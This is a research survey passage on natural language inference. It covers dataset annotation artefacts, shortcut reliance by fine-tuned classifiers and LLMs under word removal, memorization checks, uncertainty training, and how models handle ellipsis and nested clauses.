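The people who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI had to produce hypotheses quickly, and many of them used the same tricks. These tricks leave annotation artefacts, patterns that give away the label without any inference. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found several:

- To write an entailed hypothesis, people replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal".
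- For neutral hypotheses, they added a reason or purpose that the premise doesn't mention.
- For contradictions, they often used negation. They also wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo.

The instructions given to SNLI's writers may have encouraged some of these habits. They included an example about dogs in which the entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors" and the neutral hypothesis gives a purpose. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

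Gururangan and colleagues tested how well these patterns predict the label by training a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. The classifier, which counts words and two-word phrases, got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on the matched genres of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would get about 34% and 35%.

This shows that a model could get many labels right without the premise, but not that ordinary models ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do ignore it by rewriting 300 SNLI premises so that the correct label changed. They chose pairs that simple classifiers had labelled correctly, mostly ones likely to contain artefacts. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field.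 The rewritten premise put the girl on an ox in the Sahara, so it entailed the hypothesis.

RoBERTa gave the new correct label about 73% of the time, so it was clearly using the premise. It did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, at 42%. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets and found that, depending on the task and the data, some models do rely on such patterns even when they have the full input.

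Artefacts can also override a premise that the model would otherwise use correctly. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, put a single word such as "nobody" in front of SNLI hypotheses. In SNLI, 96% of the hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions. Adding words like this reduced the accuracy of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, on entailed pairs from 90.2% to 25.8%, while adding random words reduced it to 71.2%. Some of the drop therefore came from the hypothesis being malformed, but most came from the choice of word.

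Contradictions were much harder to disrupt. Putting words such as "joyously" in front of them lowered accuracy only from 91.1% to 83.6%. Verma and Agarwal think this is because contradictions already contain more giveaway words.

### Eight language models

LLMs can do the task without training on MultiNLI, so they might rely less on its artefacts. But they may have seen the test items in their pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis investigated both possibilities in November 2026 with eight LLMs and several fine-tuned classifiers. The table shows retention, the percentage of above-chance performance that each model kept when nouns were removed.

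| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasons first | 43% | 38% |

All the models that answer directly kept between 36% and 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The larger of the two OLMo models, which had the same training data, did only slightly better on sentences without nouns.

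Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the exception. It kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on shortcuts, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one model on 400 items per task, without centred accuracy to correct for any bias towards one label.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap between the datasets to MultiNLI's artefacts, which ANLI's writers had less opportunity to create. But ANLI may also depend more on names and specific facts, so removing nouns takes away more of the information its pairs require. The results for numbers suggest something like this. When the researchers removed every number, the four open models they ran themselves kept at least 96% on MultiNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI.

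Some of the other removals give more direct evidence of artefacts. With only nouns and verbs left, the same four models kept 30% to 38% on MultiNLI. Putting the adverbs back, including "not" and "never", added 19 to 24 percentage points on MultiNLI but at most 5 on ANLI. Negation also matters for real inference, but that alone wouldn't explain why adverbs help so much more on MultiNLI.

The researchers also trained a hypothesis-only classifier and labeled the test pairs it got right as easy and the rest as hard. If the LLMs use the same clues as the classifier, damage that leaves those clues intact should reduce accuracy less on easy pairs. This held for the two OLMo models and Qwen, whose accuracy without nouns fell 2.0 to 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones.

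The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed function words such as "not" and "no". Easy pairs then lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more. This is good evidence that these three models use shortcuts, because the easy pairs' advantage disappeared when the words that should cause it were removed.

The other models didn't show this pattern consistently on MultiNLI. With nouns removed, GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs. It might use clues that the simple classifier misses, such as the number of words the two texts share, or it might have memorized some of the items.

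### Pairs that no model had seen

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses in one of two styles. In the first, they followed MultiNLI's instructions and saw examples from its training data. In the second, they had to avoid the best-known clues to the label, such as negation in contradictions.

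Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only pairs on which everyone agreed. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style, 148 meant to avoid the known clues, and 52 made of sentences from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia article. A hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% right on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the pairs meant to avoid the clues, so the instructions removed most of the clues but perhaps not all.

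The table shows retention for each style.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, without clues | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
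| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | Not tested | Not tested |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the pairs without clues, though the difference was only 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When function words were removed instead, the seven models tested kept more on the pairs without clues. Memorization can't explain these differences, because none of the models could have seen the pairs. However, the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all labelled the same small set.

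The known clues also explain only part of the models' robustness. On pairs without those clues, the models still kept 37% to 57% with every noun removed, well above the 14% to 29% that direct-answering models kept on ANLI. Weaker clues may remain in these pairs, and some labels may follow from the remaining words, such as "not all" and "every single".

The eight models scored 93% to 98% on undamaged pairs without clues, so they can do this kind of inference when there is no obvious shortcut. Using shortcuts on damaged text therefore doesn't show that a model fails to understand normal text. However, these pairs were easy, and the researchers had removed any pair on which the volunteers disagreed with the intended label.

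The new set has other weaknesses. Most pairs were labelled by only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and they spent a median of 21 seconds on each pair. The hypotheses without clues were also longer, which might affect how much a model's performance drops. All the results come from English text and a single prompt per task, and the prompts didn't let the LLMs reply that a text made no sense.

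### Could the models be remembering the answers?

If memory made models robust, they should do best on damaged versions of text they had seen before. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this for OLMo 3 because most of its predecessor's pretraining data is public. They searched that data for 13-word sequences from the test pairs and found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of those from MultiNLI. Yet the OLMo models were far less robust on ANLI than on MultiNLI.

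They also compared pairs whose premises they had found in the data with the remaining pairs, using four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected by chance. The search would miss paraphrased copies, and too few hypotheses appeared in the data for a separate test.

Madaan and colleagues studied memorization with undamaged pairs, using models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that they had trained themselves. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped with the training data, but this didn't raise the models' scores. The researchers suspect the overlap comes from the premises, which are public texts that appear online without labels.

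The answer is less certain for commercial models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports signs that GPT-4 and PaLM2 had seen XNLI test items. In the test, each model had to pick out the original item from altered copies it had written itself. If the copies were poor, the model may have spotted the original without having memorised it. Even a model that has memorised an item may not recognise it once the nouns are removed.

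Memorization also can't explain why RoBERTa was the most robust model in the comparison, because it was fine-tuned on MultiNLI's training pairs, not its test pairs.

### Could they be reconstructing the sentence?

A model might also reconstruct the original sentence from a scrambled one. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) showed in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* that this is often possible. Their program cuts a scrambled sentence into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. It repeats this until it finds no better order.

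BERT scored 83.7% on the original MultiNLI pairs, 65.5% after the words were scrambled, and 79.4% after a program reordered the scrambled words in each text separately. So the words alone are usually enough to recover the original order, or at least an order that leads to the right label.

BERT seems to reconstruct the sentences only partly by itself, since the program could still raise its score by 14 points. Sinha and colleagues found some evidence of partial reconstruction. The pretrained models accepted a scrambled version more often when its words stood near the parts of speech that usually surround them. But even when almost no neighbouring words had stayed together, these models accepted about 66% of the versions.

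LLMs seem to reconstruct scrambled text more easily when some of the original order survives. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested LLMs on restoring scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, and they did better when the most informative characters stayed near their original positions. Similarly, in the tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, six LLMs scored 32% to 52% on MultiNLI when single words were shuffled and 50% to 72% when blocks of three words were shuffled.

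Missing words are much harder to recover than scrambled word order. Talman and colleagues (2022) hid the first noun in sentences from a paraphrase dataset and had RoBERTa predict it. RoBERTa was right 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. A rough prediction may sometimes be enough, such as some kind of animal where the missing noun was "dog". Still, reconstruction seems a better explanation for scrambled text than for text without nouns, where shortcuts probably matter more.

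### Is it wrong to keep the label?

Sinha and colleagues argue that a scrambled sentence can't be true or false, so it can't entail anything. By that standard, any confident label other than neutral is a mistake. But Talman and colleagues point out that MultiNLI contains many conversational fragments that aren't full statements, and people label those anyway.

It seems more sensible to ask, as with typos, whether a reader could still judge the hypothesis. The most likely word order is sometimes misleading. For example, Whitammer and colleagues' program turned a sentence about Mao Zedong developing Marx and Lenin's thesis into one about Marx and Lenin developing Mao's. If the label depended on who influenced whom, a model that kept it would be right only by luck.

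A high score on damaged text also doesn't show whether the model is unsure when it should be, because a label counts the same whether the model gives it a probability of 0.36 or 0.99. Confidence is therefore better evidence of over-stability. RoBERTa was about 95% confident on the inputs that Gupta and colleagues made meaningless, while people who labeled such pairs were right 35% of the time. RoBERTa's confidence is far too high even if some of the crowdworkers were careless.

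### Training a model to be unsure

One remedy is to train the model to spread its probability evenly when the text is scrambled. The usual measure of this spread is entropy:

H = −[p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃]

The entropy is 0 if one label has all the probability and about 1.10 if the three labels split it equally. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to give the right label on each normal MultiNLI pair and to have high entropy on a scrambled copy. Maximum acceptance fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs barely changed (90.5% before, 90.8% after).

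The 32.8% is hard to interpret because a model could get about the same maximum acceptance by labeling every scrambled pair neutral, however confident it was. It would accept all 100 versions of each neutral pair and none of the others, and about a third of the pairs are neutral. The retrained RoBERTa scored between 32.8% and 33.4% on all seven test sets, as expected if it gave nearly every scrambled pair the same label.

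That could be harmless if the label's probability is only slightly above a third, as the training intends. But maximum acceptance would be the same if the model confidently answered "neutral" every time. It would even penalise a properly unsure model whose top label varied at random, since that model would score close to 100%. Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because no model came close to 0%, but a model could hardly score 0% without knowing the correct label, since it would have to avoid that label on every version.

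Gupta and colleagues tried similar training and found that the model became much less certain on meaningless inputs and kept its original answer only 35% of the time on average. The drop in certainty is the more useful result, because a model that always gave the same label would also match its original answers about a third of the time.

### Letting a model reject an input

A model can also leave nonsensical text unlabeled. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on MultiNLI, where the ordinary RoBERTa was 87.3% accurate.

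| Method | Accuracy on normal pairs | Meaningless inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reject when confidence is low | 83.4% | 58.0% |
| Entropy training, then reject when confidence is low | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| Train with a fourth label, "invalid" | 85.4% | 97.1% |

The first method works poorly because the ordinary model assigns high confidence even to meaningless inputs. The fourth label catches almost all of these inputs but lowers accuracy on normal pairs by 1.9 points. If wrongly answering a meaningless input is as bad as getting a normal pair wrong, the fourth label is worth using only when more than about 2% of inputs are meaningless. On SNLI, it caught 98.4% of meaningless inputs without lowering accuracy.

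Training on one kind of nonsense also helped the model reject other kinds. But users also send text with typos, learner errors and broken-off sentences, which a model should usually try to answer. A model trained to reject scrambled text might reject some of this text too, so it would need testing on lightly damaged text as well as on nonsense.

Neither remedy removes the artefacts the model has learned. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting easy pairs from the training data, but this can create new patterns. For example, deleting all contradictions containing "no" makes the word a sign of entailment or neutral instead.

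Verma and Agarwal instead retrained ELECTRA on 6,000 pairs, half of which had one of their misleading words in front of the hypothesis. Accuracy on entailed pairs with words like "nobody" rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, and accuracy on normal entailed pairs fell by only 1.3 points. But they tested the model with the same kind of added words as in training, so it may have learned to ignore an odd first word and still rely on "nobody" just as much elsewhere in the sentence.

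## Can models supply what ellipsis leaves out?

Models can usually supply the missing words when the text is short and only one phrase could fill the gap. They seem to do worse when the sentence is more complicated. Most of the evidence comes from question answering and semantic parsing, because tests of NLI models include only a few dozen pairs with ellipsis.

### Kinds of ellipsis

To understand an elliptical sentence, a reader has to notice the gap, find the words that fill it (the antecedent), and fit them into the new clause. The table shows four common kinds of ellipsis. All the examples except the review come from FraCaS. MacCartney turned the original FraCaS questions into hypotheses in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*.

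| Kind | Example | What the reader supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase ellipsis | John spoke to Mary. So did Bill. | "speak to Mary" |
| Gapping | John went to Paris by car, and Bill by train. | "went to Paris" |
| Sluicing | John had his paper accepted. Bill doesn't know why. | "John had his paper accepted" |
| Verbless fragment | Fast delivery, wrong colour. | A verb, and the product the review is about |

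Verb phrase ellipsis marks the gap with an auxiliary such as "did", and sluicing marks it with a question word. Gapping has no such marker, so a program can miss the gap. Rassin, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Conjunct Resolution in the Face of Verbal Omissions*, tried "Josh likes wine and Jane water" on two grammar parsers. Both treated "Jane water" as a compound noun, like a kind of water that Josh likes. An NLI model that made this mistake would have no basis for inferring that Jane likes water.

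Fragments are different because the antecedent often isn't in the text. A customer who writes "Fast delivery, wrong colour" expects readers to see which product the review is about. In an NLI pair, the only clue may be in the other text, as with the bedsheet in the "Passt genau!" pair.

### Three hypotheses for one sentence

Rassin and colleagues' data includes the sentence "Germany knows how to do it, and we don't". The second clause leaves out the main verb phrase, "know how to do it", where "knows" has changed to "know" to fit "we". Here are three possible hypotheses, each with the label a model would choose if it only counted shared words.

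| Hypothesis | Correct label | Label suggested by word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| We don't know how to do it. | Entailment | Entailment |
| We know how to do it. | Contradiction | Entailment |
| We lack the expertise. | Entailment | Neutral |

The second hypothesis is the most misleading. Apart from the ending of "knows", all its words are in the premise, but the premise attributes the knowledge to Germany. Using negation as a shortcut doesn't help either. Negation often signals a contradiction in SNLI and MultiNLI, but here the hypothesis with "don't" is entailed and the one without it is contradicted.

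A model can also detect the gap but fill it with the wrong phrase. "Know how to do it" contains a shorter verb phrase, "do it", which also makes a grammatical sentence: "Germany knows how to do it, and we don't do it." On that reading, "We know how to do it" is neutral, because people may know how to do something and choose not to.

### Ellipsis in NLI test sets

FraCaS has 346 problems, of which 55 are about ellipsis. Only eight of these test ordinary verb phrase ellipsis, five test gapping and one tests sluicing. The rest cover related constructions, such as "Bill owns a blue one", and more complicated cases.

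Some of the problems are subtle. If John spoke to Mary at four o'clock and "so did Bill", then Bill spoke to her at four. But if the text mentions the time only in a later sentence about John, the correct answer to whether Bill spoke to her at four is "don't know".

Still, a model could do well on this section without understanding ellipsis. Nearly all the hypotheses write out the missing words, so they share most of their words with the premise. Of the first 49 problems, 37 have the answer "yes" (entailment) and only three have "no". A model that always answered "yes" would get 76% of them right.

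Other problems have more than one defensible answer. "Smith represents his company and so does Jones" could mean that Jones represents Smith's company or his own, and FraCaS accepts each as correct "on one reading". In another case, the same premises and hypothesis appear twice, once with "yes" and once with "don't know", so no consistent model can get both right.

In *A Wide-Coverage Symbolic Natural Language Inference System*, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2019) were the first to run a system on the whole section. Their program translates sentences into logic and uses the proof assistant Coq to look for a proof of the hypothesis or its negation. After removing or merging some problems and correcting a label, they report 87% accuracy on 52 cases. They attribute five of the about seven errors to trouble with groups and counting, not to the ellipsis itself.

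However, the program started from parse trees that already marked each gap, so it didn't have to detect the gaps itself. Also, about four fifths of the corrected labels are "yes", so 87% is less impressive when always answering "yes" would score about 80%.

The GLUE diagnostic set has 1,104 pairs sorted by linguistic topic. Its "Ellipsis/Implicits" category covers both ellipsis and words that are only implied. In one example, from the survey by AL Jallad and colleagues, members of Russia's ruling system "can imagine no other leader". The entailed hypothesis adds "than Putin", and the contradicted one adds "than themselves". A reader must work out who is meant, but no verb phrase is missing. A score for this category therefore doesn't measure ellipsis alone.

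Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, report results for T5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters that they fine-tuned on SNLI. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The sizes of the diagnostic categories are inferred from the reported percentages. For example, 81.37% is 83 correct answers out of 102, which fits three runs on 34 pairs.

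| Test | Pairs | Accuracy of T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's own test set | About 9,800 | 92.2% |
| MultiNLI, matched genres | About 9,800 | 88.9% |
| Diagnostic set, double negation | 28 | 92.9% |
| Diagnostic set, ellipsis and implicits | 34 | 81.4% |
| Diagnostic set, pronouns and other references | 58 | 74.7% |

The model scored almost 11 points lower on ellipsis and implicits than on its own test set. It also scored about 3 points lower on MultiNLI, so some of the drop may come from testing on text other than photo captions. With only 34 pairs, the drop amounts to about four extra wrong answers per run, and the true accuracy on this kind of item could plausibly be from 65% to 91%.

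The model did even worse on pronouns, which also require finding something mentioned elsewhere in the text. It might therefore have trouble with references in general, though these categories are too small to be sure.

Current LLMs may well do much better, but there seem to be no published scores for them on either ellipsis category. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 95 LLMs on a French version of FraCaS, but it scores all 346 problems as a single task. Since ellipsis makes up 16% of FraCaS, a model could fail every ellipsis problem and still score 84%.

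There is very little direct evidence. It consists mainly of a symbolic system's results on 52 problems and a fine-tuned classifier's results on about 34 pairs. Neither test compares the elliptical sentences with versions that include the omitted words.

### Comparing sentences with and without the gap

*Ellipsis-Dependent Reasoning* (Hardt, 2023) comes closest to such a comparison. Hardt tested five GPT-3 models on short texts such as "William went running. John did too", followed by the question "Did John go running?" Each text also had a version with the missing words written out. The task is close to NLI, since answering "yes" amounts to saying that the text entails "John went running". For each sentence structure, the models answered 500 questions about elliptical texts and 500 about the written-out versions.

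The two strongest models were nearly perfect when the elliptical clause was in a separate sentence or joined to the first clause by "and" or "but". They did much worse when one of the clauses was subordinate, as in "William went running after John did". Their accuracy on these elliptical sentences ranged from 48.8% to 85.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Their scores were lower still when the gap came before its antecedent ("Because John did, William went running") or when the text contained two different actions. They did far better on the matching versions with the missing words written out.

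Almost all of these two models' errors were "no" answers. The models may have defaulted to "no" when uncertain, so the accuracy figures could reflect a preference for that answer as well as a failure to find the missing words.

The written-out versions may also be easier because they contain the answer almost word for word. A model can match part of "William went running after John went running" to the question without understanding the rest, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from losing this match rather than from difficulty with ellipsis. These models are several generations old, and a current LLM would very likely do better on such short texts.

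### Is copying the missing phrase the hard part?

Zhang and Bos (2025), in *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, tested newer models on a different task, semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. The representation of "Ann likes grapes, and Bea does, too" must explicitly include the fact that Bea likes grapes. Researchers can therefore check whether the parser has recovered the missing phrase, which they can't tell from an NLI label.

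Zhang and Bos collected 120 cases of verb phrase ellipsis from an existing corpus and corrected their meaning representations by hand. They fine-tuned seven models as parsers and scored them by the overlap between the predicted and correct representations. Then they added 600 training examples of ellipsis, which GPT-4 wrote in pairs, one sentence with the gap and one with the missing words restored. An existing parser analysed the full sentence, and its output served as the correct answer for the shortened one. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

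| Model | Ordinary sentences | Ellipsis | Ellipsis, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 95.5 | 82.8 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.6 | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.3 | 78.1 | 89.2 |
| ByT5-Large | 91.4 | 66.2 | 72.5 |

Zhang and Bos read through the best model's output and found that it failed to copy the missing phrase in only three of the 120 cases. Most of the errors concerned the rest of the sentence. The model chose the wrong relation between the clauses (22% of errors), attached the relation in the wrong place (20%), or put tense and negation in the wrong order (16%). Elliptical sentences often have such complications, and 71 of the 120 contain a negation in the shortened clause.

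For NLI, this suggests that a model could recover "know how to do it" and still get the label wrong by mishandling "don't". This error matters more than most of the others because misreading a negation can turn a contradiction into an entailment. A parser that misses the contrast in "Ann left, but Bea didn't" can still identify who left.

But the result doesn't show that NLI classifiers can also copy missing phrases easily. Zhang and Bos trained their parsers to write out the missing phrase, and the best model was probably also trained on the extra ellipsis examples. An NLI classifier learns only from labels, and it can get many of those right without filling in any missing phrases. As with agreement errors, a model might be able to detect something without using it to choose a label.

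The 120 texts were also mostly short, and 81% of them had only one verb phrase that could fill the gap. When a text had several, the most recent one was usually right. Always choosing the most recent verb phrase would fail on the sentence about Germany, where it is "do it".

A longer text contains more phrases that a model can mistake for the antecedent. Aralikatte, Lamm and colleagues (2019), in *Ellipsis Resolution as Question Answering*, trained BERT to mark the antecedent in newspaper articles. Its best F1 score was 86.0 on 992 cases of sluicing and 78.7 on 78 cases of verb phrase ellipsis. The texts with verb phrase ellipsis averaged 984 words. For "just as it did in the 1970s", one version of the model marked a passage about going to war instead of the word "collapse". The models also had trouble when the antecedent came after the gap, as Hardt's models did. Testa, Chersoni and Lenci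 (2023), in *We Understand Elliptical Sentences, and Language Models should Too*, also found that language models had considerable difficulty retrieving a missing verb.

Hardt's results also suggest that the surrounding sentence isn't the only cause of the errors. The models he tested did worse when the words were missing, even though the rest of the sentence was the same in both versions. Zhang and Bos compare elliptical sentences with a general test set, so they can't separate the effect of the ellipsis from that of the surrounding sentence. Parsing a written-out version of each of their 120 texts would help. If the parser made the same mistakes on "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't succeed", the ellipsis would not be the problem.

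### Writing out the missing words first

If a classifier has trouble with omitted words, another program could fill them in first. Rassin and colleagues built a dataset of 10,206 sentences for this, drawn from news stories and Wikipedia-based questions and answers. Crowdworkers split each sentence into complete ones, so "Josh likes wine and Jane water" would become "Josh likes wine" and "Jane likes water".

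A fine-tuned T5-large reached an F1 score of about 82 on the verbs and arguments it had to restore, and GPT-3 reached 72 with four examples in its prompt. More data would probably not have helped T5 much, since its score stopped improving after about 3,200 training sentences. When a person compared T5's output with the original sentences, the meaning had changed in 12.1% of cases. One of these was the sentence about Germany, where T5 didn't restore "know how to do it".

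Rassin and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting improves NLI, but a rough calculation shows how much the errors could matter. Suppose that T5-3B gets 81.4% of elliptical pairs right as they are, and that a correct rewrite makes a pair as easy as an ordinary SNLI pair, at 92.2%. If every change of meaning led to a wrong label, accuracy after rewriting would be

0.879 × 92.2% ≈ 81.0%

The rewriting would then be useless. If half of the changed sentences still got the right label, accuracy would be about 87%, a gain of nearly 6 points. The real benefit could be smaller, since a correct rewrite won't remove the other difficulties in a sentence.

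Splitting sentences can also introduce errors where nothing needed restoring. In one example from the dataset, a person received three years of probation for identity theft and for giving false information. T5 split this into two statements, each mentioning three years of probation, which could suggest two separate penalties. The crowdworkers left about 5% of the sentences whole because splitting them would have changed their meaning.

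Ambiguous sentences are a further problem. "John found Mary before Bill" can mean that John found her before Bill did, or before he found Bill. A rewriter has to pick one reading, and the rewritten sentence gives the classifier no sign that the other was possible. It would be safer to write out both versions and treat the label as uncertain if the classifier labels them differently.

The rewriter may need the other text in the pair to complete a fragment. Expanding "Fits perfectly!" into "The sheet fits perfectly" assumes that both reviews are about the same sheet.

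Developers could avoid rewriting users' text by adapting the extra training that Zhang and Bos used. They could take labelled NLI pairs whose premises repeat a phrase, shorten the second mention to "did" or "didn't", and keep the original label wherever the meaning stays clear. In the parsing test, 300 added examples produced most of the improvement. An NLI version would need contradicted hypotheses as well as entailed ones. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to associate sentences ending in "did too" with entailment.

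## Are nested clauses hard in themselves?

Nesting itself seems to cause only some of the errors that NLI models make on sentences with nested clauses. More often, a model goes wrong because part of the premise looks like a statement that the premise doesn't make. This also happens in short sentences without nested clauses, so it's hard to attribute an error like the one on the German review of organic oils to nesting alone. LLMs from 2024 and 2025 handled one level of nesting fairly well, but began to make mistakes about who did what at about three levels, which are rare in ordinary text.

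### The same words in two orders

A fair test of nesting needs two sentences that differ in nothing else. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) lists pairs like this one:

- The actor who the doctor who the reporter watched visited called the dancer.
- The reporter watched the doctor who visited the actor who called the dancer.

Both sentences have the same 13 words and describe the same three events, so both entail "The doctor visited the actor". But the version that starts with the actor is much harder to read. It is centre-embedded, meaning each new clause interrupts the one before it, so the three verbs cluster near the end and the reader has to match them to the nouns in reverse order. The other version is right-branching, meaning each new clause comes at the end. Eight words separate "actor" from "called" in the centre-embedded version, compared with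 one in the right-branching version.

The kind of relative clause also matters. In "The dogs that chased the farmer ran away", the dogs do the chasing, so the clause is called a subject relative. In "The dogs that the farmer chased ran away", the farmer does the chasing, so the clause is an object relative. Both sentences use the same words and put a clause between "dogs" and "ran", but in the object relative the reader meets a second subject, "the farmer", before either subject has a verb. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) points out that a model can often find a verb's subject in right-branching sentences from nearby words alone, and that this doesn't work with centre-embedding.

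Older networks had a clear reason to fail on nested clauses. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, studied recurrent networks, which process words one at a time and store information about them in a fixed set of units. In an English network with 1,300 units, only two tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", once the network has stored that "boys" is plural, it has nowhere to store that "father" is singular. An Italian network of this kind did worse than chance on the inner verb of such sentences. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

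Attention lets newer models compare distant words directly, so they don't have this bottleneck. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well small classifiers could recover the links between subjects and verbs from LLMs' internal vectors. In centre-embedded sentences, the classifiers did better on the deeper clauses, where the subject and verb are closer together. Distance therefore seems to matter more than depth, but depth had some effect, since accuracy fell with depth in right-branching sentences, where the distance stays the same. As with grammatical errors, though, a model may have this information without using it to choose an NLI label.

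### Three shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that NLI models compare words instead of working out sentence structure. They described three heuristics that a model might use and built a test set called HANS to detect them.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
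| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

A relative clause can mislead a model that uses the subsequence heuristic, which is to answer entailment whenever the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise. The premise "The artists that supported the senators shouted" contains the hypothesis "the senators shouted", but "the senators" belongs to the relative clause, and the artists are the ones who shouted. The premise doesn't settle whether the senators shouted, so the correct label is neutral.

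"The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't entail "The tourists shouted" either, but for a different reason. Here "the tourists shouted" really is a clause, so a model can analyse the grammar correctly and still get the label wrong. The label also depends on the verb, because people can believe things that aren't true. Replacing "believed" with "knew" would change the correct label to entailment without changing the sentence's structure.

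The heuristics work well on ordinary training data. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs that fit each one:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model may not learn much even from the contradicting pairs. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to predict contradiction in these cases and keep using the heuristic everywhere else.

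HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Half are labeled entailment and half non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. The nouns and verbs go together plausibly in every sentence, so world knowledge doesn't reveal the answer. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models. All four were nearly always right on the entailed pairs but mostly scored below 10% on the others.

Nesting can't be the main reason for this. BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", which have five words each and no nested clause.

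### A nested clause or just a nearby noun?

In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) broke down the HANS results by sentence type. The table shows accuracy on non-entailed pairs. For the last column, they trained the larger BERT on ordinary text and then on text with dependency parses, which mark the words that belong together grammatically.

| Premise and hypothesis | BERT base | BERT large | BERT large with parses |
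|---|---|---|---|
| The managers next to the professors performed. → The professors performed. | 29.3% | 67.3% | 78.6% |
| The artists that supported the senators shouted. → The senators shouted. | 13.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the secretary. → The lawyer saw the secretary. | 29.9% | 90.3% | 54.6% |
| Unless the professor danced, the student waited. → The professor danced. | 76.7% | 98.7% | 90.7% |
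| The managers were advised by the athlete. → The managers advised the athlete. | 3.6% | 29.8% | 21.4% |
| The doctor slept, or the judge called the lawyer. → The doctor slept. | 0.1% | 0% | 0.8% |

The top two rows are the most useful for judging nesting because both sentences have a misleading noun just before the verb, but only the one about artists has a nested clause. BERT large did about equally well on both, so the misleading noun probably caused most of its errors. BERT base did 16 points worse with the nested clause. The two hardest rows for both models, the passive and "or", have no nested clause.

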